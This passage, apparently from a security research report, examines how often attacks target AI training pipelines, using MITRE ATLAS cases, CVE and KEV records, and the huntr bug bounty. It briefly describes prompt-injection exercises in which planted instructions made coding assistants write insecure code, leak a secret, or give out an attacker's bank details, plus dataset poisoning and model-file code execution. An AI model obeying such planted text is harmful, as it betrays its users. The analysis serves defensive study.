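Two other research teams each registered an unclaimed name and counted how often it was used. In one case, ChatGPT told users who wanted to upload a model to Hugging Face to install a package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist on PyPI. The real tool was part of the huggingface_hub package. Researchers registered the name with an empty package and recorded more than 30,000 downloads. Some of these may have come from automated systems, so the number of people fooled could be much smaller.

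In the split-view case, researchers bought lapsed domains that appeared in web-scale datasets and logged requests for the missing files, which confirmed that people were still downloading the datasets. They found that enough domains were for sale to make poisoning ten popular datasets possible, and that altering as little as 0.01 per cent of the data could be enough. They did not serve any poisoned pictures, so the case is evidence that the attack would be cheap, but it doesn't show whether anyone has tried it.

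The Google Colab case is the weakest of the fifteen. Colab runs notebooks, documents that mix text with executable code, which machine-learning engineers often share. If a user opens a malicious notebook and lets it access their Google Drive, its code can search for saved models and give an outsider access to the whole drive. In MITRE's example, the search finds a PyTorch checkpoint, but most of the account describes what a user "may" do. A researcher who wants evidence of an attack rather than an illustration of a risk could reasonably exclude the case.

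### Do Tay and VirusTotal show poisoned training?

Tay and VirusTotal are the only incidents in the table that involve training data. Showing that somebody poisoned a model's training requires evidence that hostile examples entered the training data and that the model behaved differently because it learned from them.

Security companies use VirusTotal to share samples of malicious software. In 2020, McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual number of reports of one family of ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many of the samples had arrived within a short time. Their code was between 74 and 98 per cent similar, and they all had the same compile time. Somebody had generated the variants from one file using metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code. Many of them wouldn't run, but several vendors still classified them as ransomware.

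MITRE concludes that the samples "poisoned the dataset" used by machine-learning models, but it doesn't name a model that trained on the files or compare any detector's behaviour before and after. Even a detector that had never trained on the variants might have flagged them because they closely resembled real ransomware. The uploader's purpose is also unknown, and could equally have been to poison the dataset or to test which alterations escaped detection.

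The case does establish that somebody put strange samples in a place where companies get training data. This resembles leaving a doctored model on Hugging Face, so the case belongs in the broad count. Accepting MITRE's conclusion would raise the strict count to 8 of 68 cases (11.8 per cent) and to 5 of 18 incidents (27.8 per cent).

The evidence about Tay is better because the model is known and its behavior visibly changed, as it went on to abuse people unprompted. According to MITRE, users could also use a "repeat after me" command to make Tay repeat anything they typed. Offensive messages produced that way required no learning, so only the unprompted abuse is good evidence that the model had changed.

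MITRE doesn't explain how Tay learned. Tay could have adjusted its model's weights, or stored users' phrases and reused them. The strict count includes the case because Microsoft built Tay to learn from what users said, and users deliberately corrupted that material. But the case isn't much help to a company that trains on a fixed dataset and tests the result before release, because Tay learned from strangers in public.

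If neither case counts, ATLAS has no incident involving training data. Its only evidence that attackers poison training data in the real world is therefore the cases of a chatbot in 2016 and an unexplained flood of files in 2020.

### What the count leaves out

The count excludes several cases that resemble pipeline attacks. Two of them were software supply-chain attacks with real targets, but neither interfered with the making of a model. The attack on Amazon Q altered a code repository that held an add-on for a finished AI product. In the Postmark case, a harmless package that let AI agents (programs that use a language model to take actions) send email was changed to send the attacker a copy of every message.

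Two exercises raise a similar problem. Pillar Security hid instructions in the settings files that coding assistants read, which made the assistants write insecure code. Microsoft's researchers used text on GitHub to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reveal a secret from an automated build system. Either method could work against a machine-learning team or a team making a video game. The count leaves them out because MITRE doesn't connect them with training.

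The phrase "data poisoning" also causes confusion. In several cases, researchers planted text in the documents that an assistant searches to answer questions. This technique can be very effective, as when Zenity got Microsoft 365 Copilot to give out an attacker's bank details. But it doesn't change the model, so removing the document ends the attack. If a model has already learned from a bad training example, deleting that example from the training set has no effect on the model.

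A more generous reader could add four of the excluded cases to the broad count: Amazon Q, the coding-assistant settings, the Claude Code exercise and the Android apps that Microsoft researchers repackaged with a backdoor. That would give 19 of 68 cases (27.9 per cent) and 7 of 18 incidents (38.9 per cent). A sceptic could remove Tay and Clearview from the strict count, leaving 5 of 68 cases (7.4 per cent) and 2 of 18 incidents (11.1 per cent). The share of incidents therefore ranges from about a tenth to nearly two fifths, depending on which cases are included, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

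Searching the file for techniques is less reliable than reading the cases. Eleven of the first forty cases contain a step that MITRE classifies as AI supply-chain compromise. Ten of these are in the broad count, and the other is the Android apps case, where the compromise was hypothetical. A search for that technique misses Clearview, the Azure exercise and split-view poisoning. A search for data poisoning finds only VirusTotal, Tay and split-view poisoning, and no data was actually poisoned in the split-view case.

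### How the newer cases changed the shares

The pipeline share has fallen considerably since late 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 42 case studies for version 5.1.0, released in November of that year. The current file also contains 42 records with creation dates up to that month, so the same rules can be applied to the older set. The comparison uses the current wording of those records, some of which MITRE has since revised.

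| | First 42 cases | 26 cases added since | All 68 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, all cases | 7 of 42 (16.7%) | 0 of 26 (0%) | 7 of 68 (10.3%) |
| Broad, all cases | 13 of 42 (31.0%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 15 of 68 (22.1%) |
| Strict, incidents | 4 of 11 (36.4%) | 0 of 7 (0%) | 4 of 18 (22.2%) |
| Broad, incidents | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 0 of 7 (0%) | 6 of 18 (33.3%) |

In November 2025, most ATLAS incidents involved the pipeline, at least in the broad sense. Eight months later, one in three did. No pipeline incident had been removed from the catalog, and the share fell only because the total number of incidents grew.

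Much of the fall in the strict share comes from cases about AI agents. Fourteen of the 26 newer cases, including the four OpenClaw cases, concern agents or assistants that can use tools. Adding only these fourteen to the November set would have lowered the strict share from 16.7 to 12.5 per cent. The other twelve account for the rest of the fall. Some of them involve malware or the misuse of finished models, and the two on planted models belong in the broad count.

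Agents account for less of the fall in the incident share. Only two of the seven newer incidents, Amazon Q and Postmark, concern agents. Three involve malware that used an AI service or tried to fool one. The other two are the alleged copying of Claude and the activity of Storm-2139, a group that used stolen credentials to bypass safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

None of this shows that pipelines have become safer, since a defender who trains models still faces the same seven strict cases. Anyone who quotes an ATLAS percentage should name the release it comes from, because the figure can be badly out of date within months.

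### A study that found more attacks on training

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) gives training a much more prominent place. It names testing, inference (using a finished model to produce an answer), training and data collection as the phases that attackers target most. The abstract has a slightly different emphasis, saying that the dominant techniques disproportionately affect inference and pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a general-purpose model.

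Their study covers 93 threats, of which 26 come from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from peer-reviewed literature. The researchers also examined 854 machine-learning code repositories, using GitHub and a database of Python security advisories. They wanted to know which techniques attackers use, which phases and models these affect, and which threats ATLAS lacks.

Foundjem and colleagues built a system of cooperating AI agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to process more than 300 scientific articles. The system retrieves relevant passages and extracts the attack techniques, vulnerabilities and phases involved. The researchers then connect these in a graph to compare sources and see which phases a threat affects. This makes it practical to cover a large literature, but many of the classifications start from what a language model extracted from a paper. The ATLAS count above,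 by contrast, can be checked line by line against one public file.

The study found several threats missing from ATLAS, including the theft of models through commercial interfaces, the leakage of training data that a model has memorised, and attacks that use a model's preferences between candidate prompts to find one that works. All three happen when somebody queries a finished model, so adding them to ATLAS would lower the pipeline share further. The study also stresses techniques that do belong to the pipeline, such as poisoning in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

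The biggest reason the results differ is the choice of sources. Fifty-five of the 93 threats, or 59 per cent, come from the literature. A researcher can publish a new way to poison a model after testing it on a public dataset, and it counts as a threat even if no attacker ever uses it. ATLAS also includes plenty of research, but MITRE looks mainly for attacks on products and working systems, which are easier to test from outside than somebody else's training run.

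Foundjem and colleagues describe their 26 ATLAS threats as "real-world incidents", but they can't all be incidents in the sense used here, because the November 2025 set had only 11. If each threat came from a separate case, at least 15 of the 26 were exercises, and no more than 23 of the 93 threats, about a quarter, could come from events that happened to an unwilling target. Even 23 is generous, because the AI Incident Database also records harm that nobody intended.

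The studies also classify attacks differently. Foundjem and colleagues record the phases that a threat affects, and one threat can affect several. For example, a hidden backdoor may enter during training and do its damage during inference. The ATLAS count includes only attacks that interfered with the making of the victim's model, so it leaves out attacks on testing or inference alone.

Counting phases can also confuse the attacker's training with the victim's. To fool the company's detector of malicious web traffic, for example, Palo Alto Networks researchers collected about 60 million records and trained their own model to practise on. The attack involved data collection and training, but the researchers did not tamper with the real detector's data or training. Six of the first forty ATLAS cases include a step in which the attackers trained a copy or a stand-in, and none of the six is a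 pipeline attack even in the broad sense. If some of the phase labels in the larger study come from steps like these, they make training look like a more common target than it was.

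## What vulnerability databases say about pipeline software

Vulnerability databases hold far more records than ATLAS, but the records describe software flaws rather than attacks. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025, about ninety for every ATLAS case study. A defender can look up a tool and learn within minutes whether the installed version has a known flaw. The databases are of little use for estimating how often attackers target training data, because a poisoned dataset almost never gets an entry.

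### From a report to an advisory

A CVE record is short. It names the product and the affected versions, describes the flaw and links to further information.

NIST, the American standards agency, imports these records into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It can add a severity score from 0 to 10 under the CVSS scheme, a weakness type from the standard CWE list, and a product name in a fixed format that scanners can match against an inventory. NIST fell badly behind with this work in 2024. A scanner that relies on NVD's product names can miss a flaw that has had a public CVE number for months.

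Advisory databases organised by package are usually more useful to Python developers. GitHub runs one, and the volunteers who maintain Python's packaging tools run another for PyPI. Both identify a package by the name used to install it and list the affected versions. Google's OSV service collects these and many other advisories in one format.

### Looking up a pipeline tool

The insurer's engineers could start by running a scanner that uses OSV on a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package in their training environment. The file should include indirect dependencies, since the flaw may be in a package nobody on the team has heard of. Graphics drivers, container software and storage servers don't come from PyPI, so the engineers have to look up their vulnerabilities separately.

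Inconsistent names make vulnerabilities harder to look up and count. A developer installs "langflow", but ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) lists the product as IBM Langflow. One flaw can also have separate CVE, GitHub and PyPI identifiers, and a careless count will treat it as three. The CVE number is the safest search term. *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) at one point attributes CVE-2026-64849 to Progress LoadMaster, an unrelated product, before correctly describing it as a flaw in MLflow.

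MLflow is an experiment tracker, a tool that records the settings, results and files of each training run. According to Paganini, versions before 3.15.0 let someone who hasn't logged in make the MLflow server send requests for them. This is useful to an attacker because the server can often reach internal systems that the attacker can't.

If the insurer runs an older version, the scanner will report a hit. The insurer would still have to check its network to learn whether an outsider can reach the server, and its logs to learn whether anyone has tried.

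Finding no entries for a tool is even weaker evidence, because nobody may have examined it, or someone may have found a flaw and had nowhere to report it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) collected 168 disclosure policies from a list of 264 AI vendors, which suggests that about a third of the vendors had no policy.

### Malicious packages

CVE numbers identify vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in legitimate software, so a package written to steal passwords usually doesn't get one. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, keeps a separate public collection of malicious packages in OSV's format, with identifiers that begin with MAL. Each entry names the package, the registry that carried it and the harmful versions.

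A match in this feed is much more serious than a match for a vulnerable package, for which the usual fix is an upgrade. If the insurer has installed a malicious package, it should assume that an attacker has already run code on the machine, and it should replace every key and password stored there.

A scan that matches packages by name alone, without checking where they came from, can flag legitimate ones. It would flag PyTorch's own torchtriton, for example, along with the malicious package of the same name on PyPI.

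The feed is a poor basis for counting pipeline attacks. It has no field for machine learning, so a researcher would have to search for names that resemble those of popular ML packages. That search would miss general-purpose malware that steals from ML engineers and other users alike. An entry also doesn't show that a victim installed the package. The package's author may not even be a criminal, because security researchers publish test packages too.

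### Why a poisoned dataset has no natural place

Path traversal is a common flaw in software that handles files. Suppose an experiment tracker lets users request a file from a training run by name, and the server looks for that name in the run's folder. An attacker can request a name that starts with "../", which means "go up one folder" on most computers. By repeating "../" enough times, the attacker can reach a file of cloud keys elsewhere on the server. If the tracker also accepts uploads, the same trick may let the attacker overwrite a saved model.

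This fits easily into a vulnerability database. The poisoned car photographs on a lapsed domain do not.

| Field | Path traversal in an experiment tracker | Poisoned pictures in a public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The tracker | A list of web addresses, plus whatever each user downloaded from them |
| Affected versions | Every release before the fix | Copies downloaded after the attacker changed the pictures, often with no version number |
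| Weakness type | CWE-22, path traversal | Hard to assign, since no code malfunctions |
| Severity | Depends mainly on which files the attacker can read or change | Depends on which models learn from the pictures and what people use them for |
| Fix | Install the new release | Find and remove the pictures, then retrain every affected model |

The second column describes one defect that every user of an old release shares. The third describes dataset poisoning, where two companies can download the same dataset a week apart and only one gets the poisoned version, but neither can tell from the dataset's name which version it has.

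This is partly a matter of habit. If publishers numbered their datasets and issued a checksum (a short code that changes whenever the file does) for every picture, an advisory could list the bad copies, but it still couldn't offer a patch for models already trained on them.

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) calls for clear standards for classifying AI-specific weaknesses and fitting them into existing vulnerability management. Until such standards exist, a search for poisoned datasets in the CVE catalog will return almost nothing, which is not evidence that datasets are safe.

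### AVID before and after its relaunch

In principle, AVID can record a poisoned dataset. Its taxonomy divides risks into security, ethics and performance, and the security category includes data poisoning, supply-chain compromise and model theft. Older AVID vulnerability entries can concern a dataset, a model or a whole system. The taxonomy also sorts risks by six stages of development: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment.

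Few entries use the part about poisoning. AVID's *Database* lists 39 vulnerabilities from 2022 and 2023, and only the VirusTotal entry has poisoning in its title. The first sixteen entries for 2023, including that one, came from ATLAS and follow the order of its cases, leaving out Tay. A researcher who cites AVID may therefore be citing MITRE indirectly. For example, *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on AI security and vulnerability disclosure, cites two exploits from AVID, a malicious dependency and a bypassed malware detector, and both are ATLAS cases.

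Majumdar later announced in *What's New in AVID* that AVID would concentrate on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and agents and the tools for building them. The first release after the change added 277 reports. AVID has stopped adding vulnerabilities, which it treats as recurring failures, because people in the field don't agree on what an AI vulnerability is. It now accepts only reports, each describing one concrete occurrence. Users can also classify entries under other schemes, including ATLAS techniques.

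Krawczyk and colleagues make two claims about AVID that are now out of date. They count only ten reports, and they describe the database as focused on development, with no coverage of deployment. The second claim was doubtful from the start, because the AVID report they reproduce as an example is labeled "Deployment".

By 23 March 2026 the database listed 707 reports for that year alone. They break down as follows:

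| Kind of report | Number | Share of 707 |
|---|---|---|
| Results of one automated test on one model, from the scanner Garak | 511 | 72.3% |
| Flaws with a CVE number in the title | 93 | 13.2% |
| Other reports, mostly of ways around a model's safeguards | 103 | 14.6% |

The Garak reports cover only six models. Most record how a finished model responded to one type of hostile prompt, so they don't concern the pipeline. AVID dated 270 of the 707 reports to two days in March, which suggests automated imports rather than a sudden rise in discoveries.

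Of the 93 CVE reports in AVID, twelve concern PyTorch, Keras, MLflow or Picklescan, and another 33 concern OpenClaw. Four of the twelve describe ways to crash Picklescan or bypass its checks. The flaws in the CVE reports already have public records elsewhere, so AVID is useful as a reading list but adds nothing to a count of pipeline vulnerabilities.

### Half of the flaws unfixed?

The most striking figure about flaws in AI software comes from a poster at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, collected 6,427 public reports from huntr, the bug bounty programme. Among AI and ML vulnerabilities with an assigned severity, 49.5 per cent remained unfixed after disclosure. Among the others, 99.7 per cent had a fix. (The poster elsewhere gives the unfixed share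 of the others as 0.03 per cent, but 0.3 is the figure that matches.)

Ayala and Garcia take the gap as a sign that AI flaws are harder to patch. The most common type of flaw in their data, path traversal (11.3 per cent), makes this doubtful, because programmers have known how to fix it for decades. The gap seems at least as likely to come from small or abandoned projects.

The two groups also come from different periods, with the AI reports dating from September 2023 to February 2025 and the comparison reports from September 2021 to September 2023. When collection ended, the newest comparison report was already 17 months old, while some AI reports had only just come out. How huntr published reports may matter even more. The sample includes only public reports, so if huntr in its earlier years tended to publish a report after the maintainers had fixed the flaw, nearly all the flaws in the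 comparison group would be fixed simply because of how the reports were selected.

The results are preliminary and don't prove that AI developers are careless. But they are a useful warning that an engineer who finds a flaw in an AI tool can't assume there is a newer version to install, and may have to isolate the tool or stop using it.

The poster also reports that 44.4 per cent of the CVE numbers assigned to AI flaws were missing from NVD, so anyone who searched only NVD would have missed those flaws. Ayala and Garcia partly blame NIST's backlog. Another possible cause is that an authorised body can reserve a CVE number long before it publishes the record, and NVD can't import the record until then.

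### How severe the flaws are, and where they sit

In Ayala and Garcia's data, 72.2 per cent of the AI flaws had high or critical severity, compared with 24.6 per cent of all flaws in NVD for 2022. They also cite Kathikar, Nair and colleagues (2023), who traced models on Hugging Face to their source code on GitHub and scanned it. Of the flaws that scan found, 36.0 per cent were high-severity.

Trend Micro reports a much lower figure, with 26.2 per cent of its 6,086 AI-related CVEs scoring 7 or above, the usual threshold for high severity. This is close to the NVD share for all software. The high share on huntr is probably due in large part to what bounty hunters choose to look for and how they score it, although unscored flaws may also be lowering Trend Micro's percentage.

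Trend Micro counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, 34.6 per cent more than in the previous year, while CVEs of all kinds grew by 17.9 per cent. The AI total covers eight kinds of product, including tools for language models, servers that connect models to other software, and traditional ML and graphics-processor software. Many of these products run only after a model's release, so the total is too broad to use as a count of pipeline flaws. A rise in recorded flaws can also mean that more people are looking for them.

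None of these figures can be turned into shares for data, code and storage. Ayala and Garcia classify flaws by type of mistake. After path traversal, the most common types were:

- improper access control (7.6 per cent)
- denial of service, which makes a program unavailable (5.9 per cent)
- operating-system command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine (5.5 per cent)
- stored cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page for other users to run (4.2 per cent).

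Command injection clearly lets an attacker run code. Path traversal is harder to classify, because the same flaw might let an attacker read training data, overwrite a script or copy a saved model, depending on which folder they reach.

Ayala and Garcia note that this list doesn't match the expert list of top ML security risks published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. This is unsurprising because the OWASP list includes data poisoning, and a bounty programme that pays for flaws in code has no way to accept a poisoned dataset as a submission.

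Krawczyk and colleagues cite a breakdown of attacks by level, but the figures are unusable unless someone can establish where they came from. The breakdown is from an analysis of 500 attacks in an "AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset", which they attribute to ATLAS. It classes 53.6 per cent as model-level, 35.2 per cent as data-level and 11.2 per cent as deployment-level. ATLAS has only 68 case studies, so the 500 attacks can't be ATLAS cases.

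### Which flaws have attackers used?

Attackers never use most vulnerabilities. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws but almost none* that in the first half of 2026 VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, identified 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find. It found confirmed exploitation of fourteen, or 1.3 per cent, which was about the same as the rate for vulnerabilities in general. The sample covers software of any kind, so the figure doesn't measure how often attackers exploit ML tools.

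The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog (KEV) is the best public source for identifying which flaws attackers have used. CISA, the American government's cyber-defence agency, maintains it and adds a flaw when it has evidence of real attacks. The catalog is free to download as a spreadsheet or a structured data file, so the engineers can match it against their list of CVE numbers automatically. Each entry gives the date CISA added the flaw, the action required, the deadline for federal agencies, and whether CISA knows the flaw has been used in ransomware campaigns.

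At least four entries concern tools for building AI systems:

| Tool | CVE number | Affected versions | Added to KEV | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | CVE-2025-3248 | Before 1.3.0 | 5 May 2025 | Run code without logging in |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | August 2026 | Run code without logging in |
| Ray | CVE-2025-62593 | Before 2.52.0 | 17 August 2026 | Run code through a victim's web browser |
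| MLflow | CVE-2026-64849 | Before 3.15.0 | August 2026 | Make the server send requests |

Langflow is mainly a tool for building applications and agents from finished models, so its two entries fall outside the pipeline in most organisations. SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list* quotes a researcher at the security company Qualys who said attackers had used the 2025 flaw to install reverse shells and cryptocurrency miners. A data team that ran Langflow on the same machines as its training jobs would have been exposed to these attacks.

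Ray and MLflow are part of the pipeline, and CISA added the entries for these two flaws in August 2026. An entry's date shows when CISA acted, and the attacks may have begun much earlier.

Waiting for an entry is therefore a bad way to decide when to patch. According to Joos, half of exploited flaws now have their first confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 a year earlier. In *KEVology*, Beardsley, the former head of CISA's KEV section, argues that the catalog is meant as a signal to help defenders set priorities, not as a simple list of things to fix.

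A CISA entry is good evidence of at least one incident, but it can't replace an ATLAS case study because CISA doesn't publish who the victims were, how many there were or what the attackers took. Adding the Ray and MLflow entries to the ATLAS incident count would mix flaws with incidents.

A flaw's absence from CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* does little to show that attackers haven't used it. The catalog had 1,380 entries in mid-2025, fewer than one for every 200 CVEs in Trend Micro's database. CISA also lists only vulnerabilities that have a CVE number and a clear remedy, which excludes leaked storage keys and lapsed domains, however often attackers use them.

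The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* explains that an attacker can reach the flaw in the Ray entry through a browser such as Firefox or Safari, without direct network access to Ray. Keeping Ray on a private network was the standard advice for the different flaw behind ShadowRay, but it isn't enough here because an engineer's browser may be able to reach both the private network and the attacker's website. The engineer needs to install Ray 2.52.0 or later.

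## What the huntr bug bounty recorded, and what became of its archive

Many CVE records for ML tools began as reports to huntr. Researchers hoping for money or credit tested copies of the software that they ran themselves, so their reports are evidence of flaws, not attacks.

Defenders valued the reports because they explained flaws in more detail than CVE records do and usually included a working demonstration. Palo Alto Networks closed the open-source part of the programme in the summer of 2026 and doesn't guarantee access to the old reports after the end of October.

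### From submission to publication

Huntr originally accepted reports on any GitHub project. Protect AI bought it in August 2023 and removed the projects unrelated to AI. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2025) states that huntr has covered only AI and ML software since 30 November 2023.

To report a flaw, a researcher first filled in a form. Huntr asked for a demonstration that the flaw could be exploited in practice and for the exact installation settings the researcher had used. At this stage, only the researcher, the project's maintainers and huntr's staff could read the report.

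Huntr then invited the maintainers to judge whether the flaw was real. If they didn't respond, Huntr's staff would rule on the report within 45 days. A valid report earned the researcher a bounty and, where appropriate, a CVE number. Huntr also paid a bounty for the fix.

Huntr queued a report for publication 90 days after the researcher created it, unless the maintainers asked for more time. Its rules didn't require a patch before publication, which may be one reason so many public reports on AI software described unfixed flaws.

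Some valid reports never got a CVE number. Huntr generally deferred to maintainers who thought a flaw was too minor for one, but it could overrule them if the flaw put many users at risk.

A path traversal flaw in MLflow, CVE-2023-6831, went through this process. Huntr, one of the bodies authorised to assign CVE numbers, assigned this one. According to the copy of the record at GCVE, a public vulnerability database, huntr reserved the number and published the record within twenty seconds, just after midnight on 15 December 2023, so an automated job presumably did both. The record links to the huntr report and to a change in MLflow's code. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Platforms* lists the flaw among four in MLflow with the maximum severity score of 10.

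The wait for a ruling depended heavily on the project. In spring 2026, Huntr's *mlflow / mlflow* page listed a review time of 5 days. The *huggingface / transformers* page, which covers a popular library for training and running language models, listed 9 days. The *gradio-app / gradio* page, which covers a tool for building model demonstrations, listed 43 days, and several reports from the first half of 2025 were still pending there in March 2026.

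### What huntr accepted and what it paid

The open-source programme covered flaws in the code of the projects that huntr listed, but it excluded much of what goes wrong in a pipeline. In the example of Kiln, the imaginary training tool that runs any code in a checkpoint, the engineer who posted a cloud key online caused the most harm, but huntr rejected reports about secrets and private keys. The bank's red team would also have had nothing to submit, because huntr excluded flaws that affect live systems.

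Huntr marked reports as informational if the software only loaded pickle files on the user's own machine, but made an exception for tools that let remote users upload such files over a network. If Kiln's checkpoints were pickle files, huntr would probably have marked the report from the student who found Kiln's flaw as informational too, and she might have earned nothing.

Huntr also treated flaws in automated build systems as informational, unless the maintainers asked for a ruling. It usually rejected reports about outdated dependencies unless the researcher could exploit the flaw through the project itself.

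Huntr ran a separate programme for model files. Its *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* describes two broad kinds of flaw. One arises in deserialization, the step that turns a saved file back into a working model, when an attacker can insert harmful code into the file. The other is a backdoor, which is hidden malicious behaviour built into the model. The programme paid up to $1,500 for flaws in pickle files and up to $3,000 for flaws in any other format. Huntr based each award on severity and impact, and described its judgement as subjective.

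The lower ceiling for pickle makes sense because it has long been public knowledge that a pickle file can run code. The programme was still in beta, and huntr couldn't promise a CVE number or a date for public disclosure. It was therefore the part of huntr least certain to leave a public record, even though it was the closest to the insurer's risk in downloading a model.

Rewards in the open-source programme varied widely. Protect AI offered $50,000 in its first contest, which focused on Transformers. In May 2026 the MLflow page listed a reward of $0 at every level of severity, although researchers had submitted dozens of reports that spring. If the reward was already $0 when they submitted them, they presumably wanted a CVE number or points on huntr's leaderboard.

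### A flaw in Keras: CVE-2025-1550

Keras saves a model as a ZIP archive with a name ending in .keras. Akçam explains in *Inside CVE-2025-1550* that the archive contains the trained weights, general information and a configuration file that describes the model's structure. When an engineer loads the model, Keras rebuilds it from the configuration file.

In vulnerable versions, an attacker could edit the configuration to name any Python function and its arguments, and Keras would run it during loading. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), this worked even with Keras's "safe mode" on. If the insurer's engineers had downloaded such a file to tune on their photographs, the attacker's code would have run with the engineers' permissions before any training began.

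Google reserved the CVE number on 21 February 2025 and published the record on 11 March. The flaw's severity score is 7.3, rated high even though the attacker needs somebody to load the file. In July 2025 CISA marked the flaw as having a public demonstration, one grade below known exploitation.

The CVE record and GitHub's advisory differ on which versions the flaw affects. The CVE record lists versions from 3.0.0 up to, but not including, 3.8.0. The advisory, which Corgea's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* reproduces, lists 3.9 as the first fixed version. It is safer to treat 3.8 as vulnerable, because an unnecessary upgrade takes little work.

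The fix wasn't complete either. In August 2025 another advisory, OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), scored 8.8 and described a way around the fix using functions built into Keras. GitHub's advice to load models only from trusted sources will stay useful longer than advice to upgrade to a particular version, but it is hard to follow for a team that fine-tunes models published by strangers.

It is also unclear who found the flaw first. The CVE record credits Gabriele Digregorio and contains no link to huntr. In its introduction to Akçam's article, huntr claims that Akçam found the flaw while exploring the model file programme, before Google filed the CVE. Both researchers may have found it independently, but the article gives no submission date that could settle the question. A search for huntr's findings that relied on links in CVE records would miss this one.

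### Data, code and storage in the reports

Nobody appears to have counted huntr's published reports by asset class. Huntr's public list showed only the 100 most recent disclosures, and Ayala and Garcia sorted their much larger collection by type of mistake.

*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers reusable software for building and running AI systems. It draws on advisory databases, company write-ups and huntr reports since January 2024. Merging entries about the same flaw reduced 597 records to 251 vulnerabilities in 18 projects.

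Of the 232 vulnerabilities with enough public detail to compare, nine (3.9 per cent) involved unsafe loading of model files. Three other patterns that recurred across projects were more common:

- 16 flaws let an attacker exhaust the resources of a server that runs models
- 13 let an attacker get around access controls
- 11 made a server fetch an address of the attacker's choice.

The 3.9 per cent figure is too low to use as the pipeline share, because broken access control can also expose stored datasets and these four patterns cover only 49 of the 232 flaws.

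The titles on huntr's MLflow page give a rough idea of how reports about one pipeline tool divide by asset. In May 2026 the page showed the 31 newest reports. Huntr had marked 24 as duplicates and three as not applicable, and the researchers had closed the other four themselves. A duplicate repeats an earlier report, so it is more likely than the others to describe a real flaw, although huntr could have rejected the original too. The table classifies the 24 duplicates by what an attacker could do, according to their titles.

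| Claimed effect | Reports | Share of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Run code or commands | 18 | 75.0% |
| Make the server send requests | 3 | 12.5% |
| Get past missing permission checks | 2 | 8.3% |
| Read files on the server | 1 | 4.2% |

The 18 reports in the first row belong under code, but four of them concern the parts of MLflow that serve a finished model. The flaws in the other 14, which make up 58.3 per cent of the 24 reports, could affect code in the pipeline. The flaws involving permissions and reading files could expose storage, depending on what the server holds. None of the titles mentions altered training examples.

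These figures describe what researchers claimed about one project over a few weeks. There must be fewer than 24 separate flaws, because three of the titles concern the same function and at least two others the same incomplete fix. Readers can't calculate an acceptance rate from the page, because Huntr's 90 days had not yet passed for reports from those weeks and any that it accepted were probably still private.

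### Why the open-source programme closed

Palo Alto Networks acquired huntr in July 2025. A year later it turned the site into a competition in which researchers try to make AI agents break their own rules. Huntr stopped accepting open-source reports on 30 June 2026 and locked the existing ones on 31 July. It said it would do its best to process the queue before the lock, but any report left unprocessed stays private and earns no bounty.

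Huntr said the main reason for the change was the burden on maintainers, who had to check every report. Palo Alto Networks also mentioned slow rulings, duplicate reports and arguments over severity scores. In the new contests, software detects whether an attack has worked, so nobody has to write or review a report.

Maintainers had made similar complaints in stronger terms. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, stopped accepting reports through huntr. Its security team wrote in *huntr.com discontinued* that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". By then, most reports Apache received from any source involved a language model, but the team found those from huntr especially sloppy. It told huntr of the decision and got no reply.

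MLflow's maintainers also have a policy of closing any report from huntr or a similar platform without reading it, because too many were duplicates, spam or claims that nobody could reproduce. They ask researchers to use GitHub's private reporting instead.

Some of this friction predates the flood of AI-written reports. In early 2024, Ayala and colleagues surveyed and interviewed open-source maintainers, most of whom they found through huntr. Among the 90 people who rated the difficulties, the top two were the pressure to review reports and bounty hunters who cared mainly about money or CVE numbers. They also rated private disclosure as one of the two greatest benefits, so closing the programme took away something maintainers valued.

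Other bounty programmes have had the same trouble. Google stopped taking reports of product flaws in its own open-source software on 1 October 2026 because most of the automated submissions it received were invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). This makes huntr's explanation credible. Palo Alto Networks probably had a commercial reason as well, since it says huntr will help strengthen Prisma AIRS, its AI security product.

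The new contests cannot replace the old programme as a source on pipeline attacks, because their targets are finished agents, such as a stock brokerage assistant or a medical triage bot, which contestants attack by writing prompts. A researcher who finds a flaw in a training tool now has to report it to the project directly. Huntr advised maintainers to move to alternatives such as GitHub's security advisories.

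### What is still available

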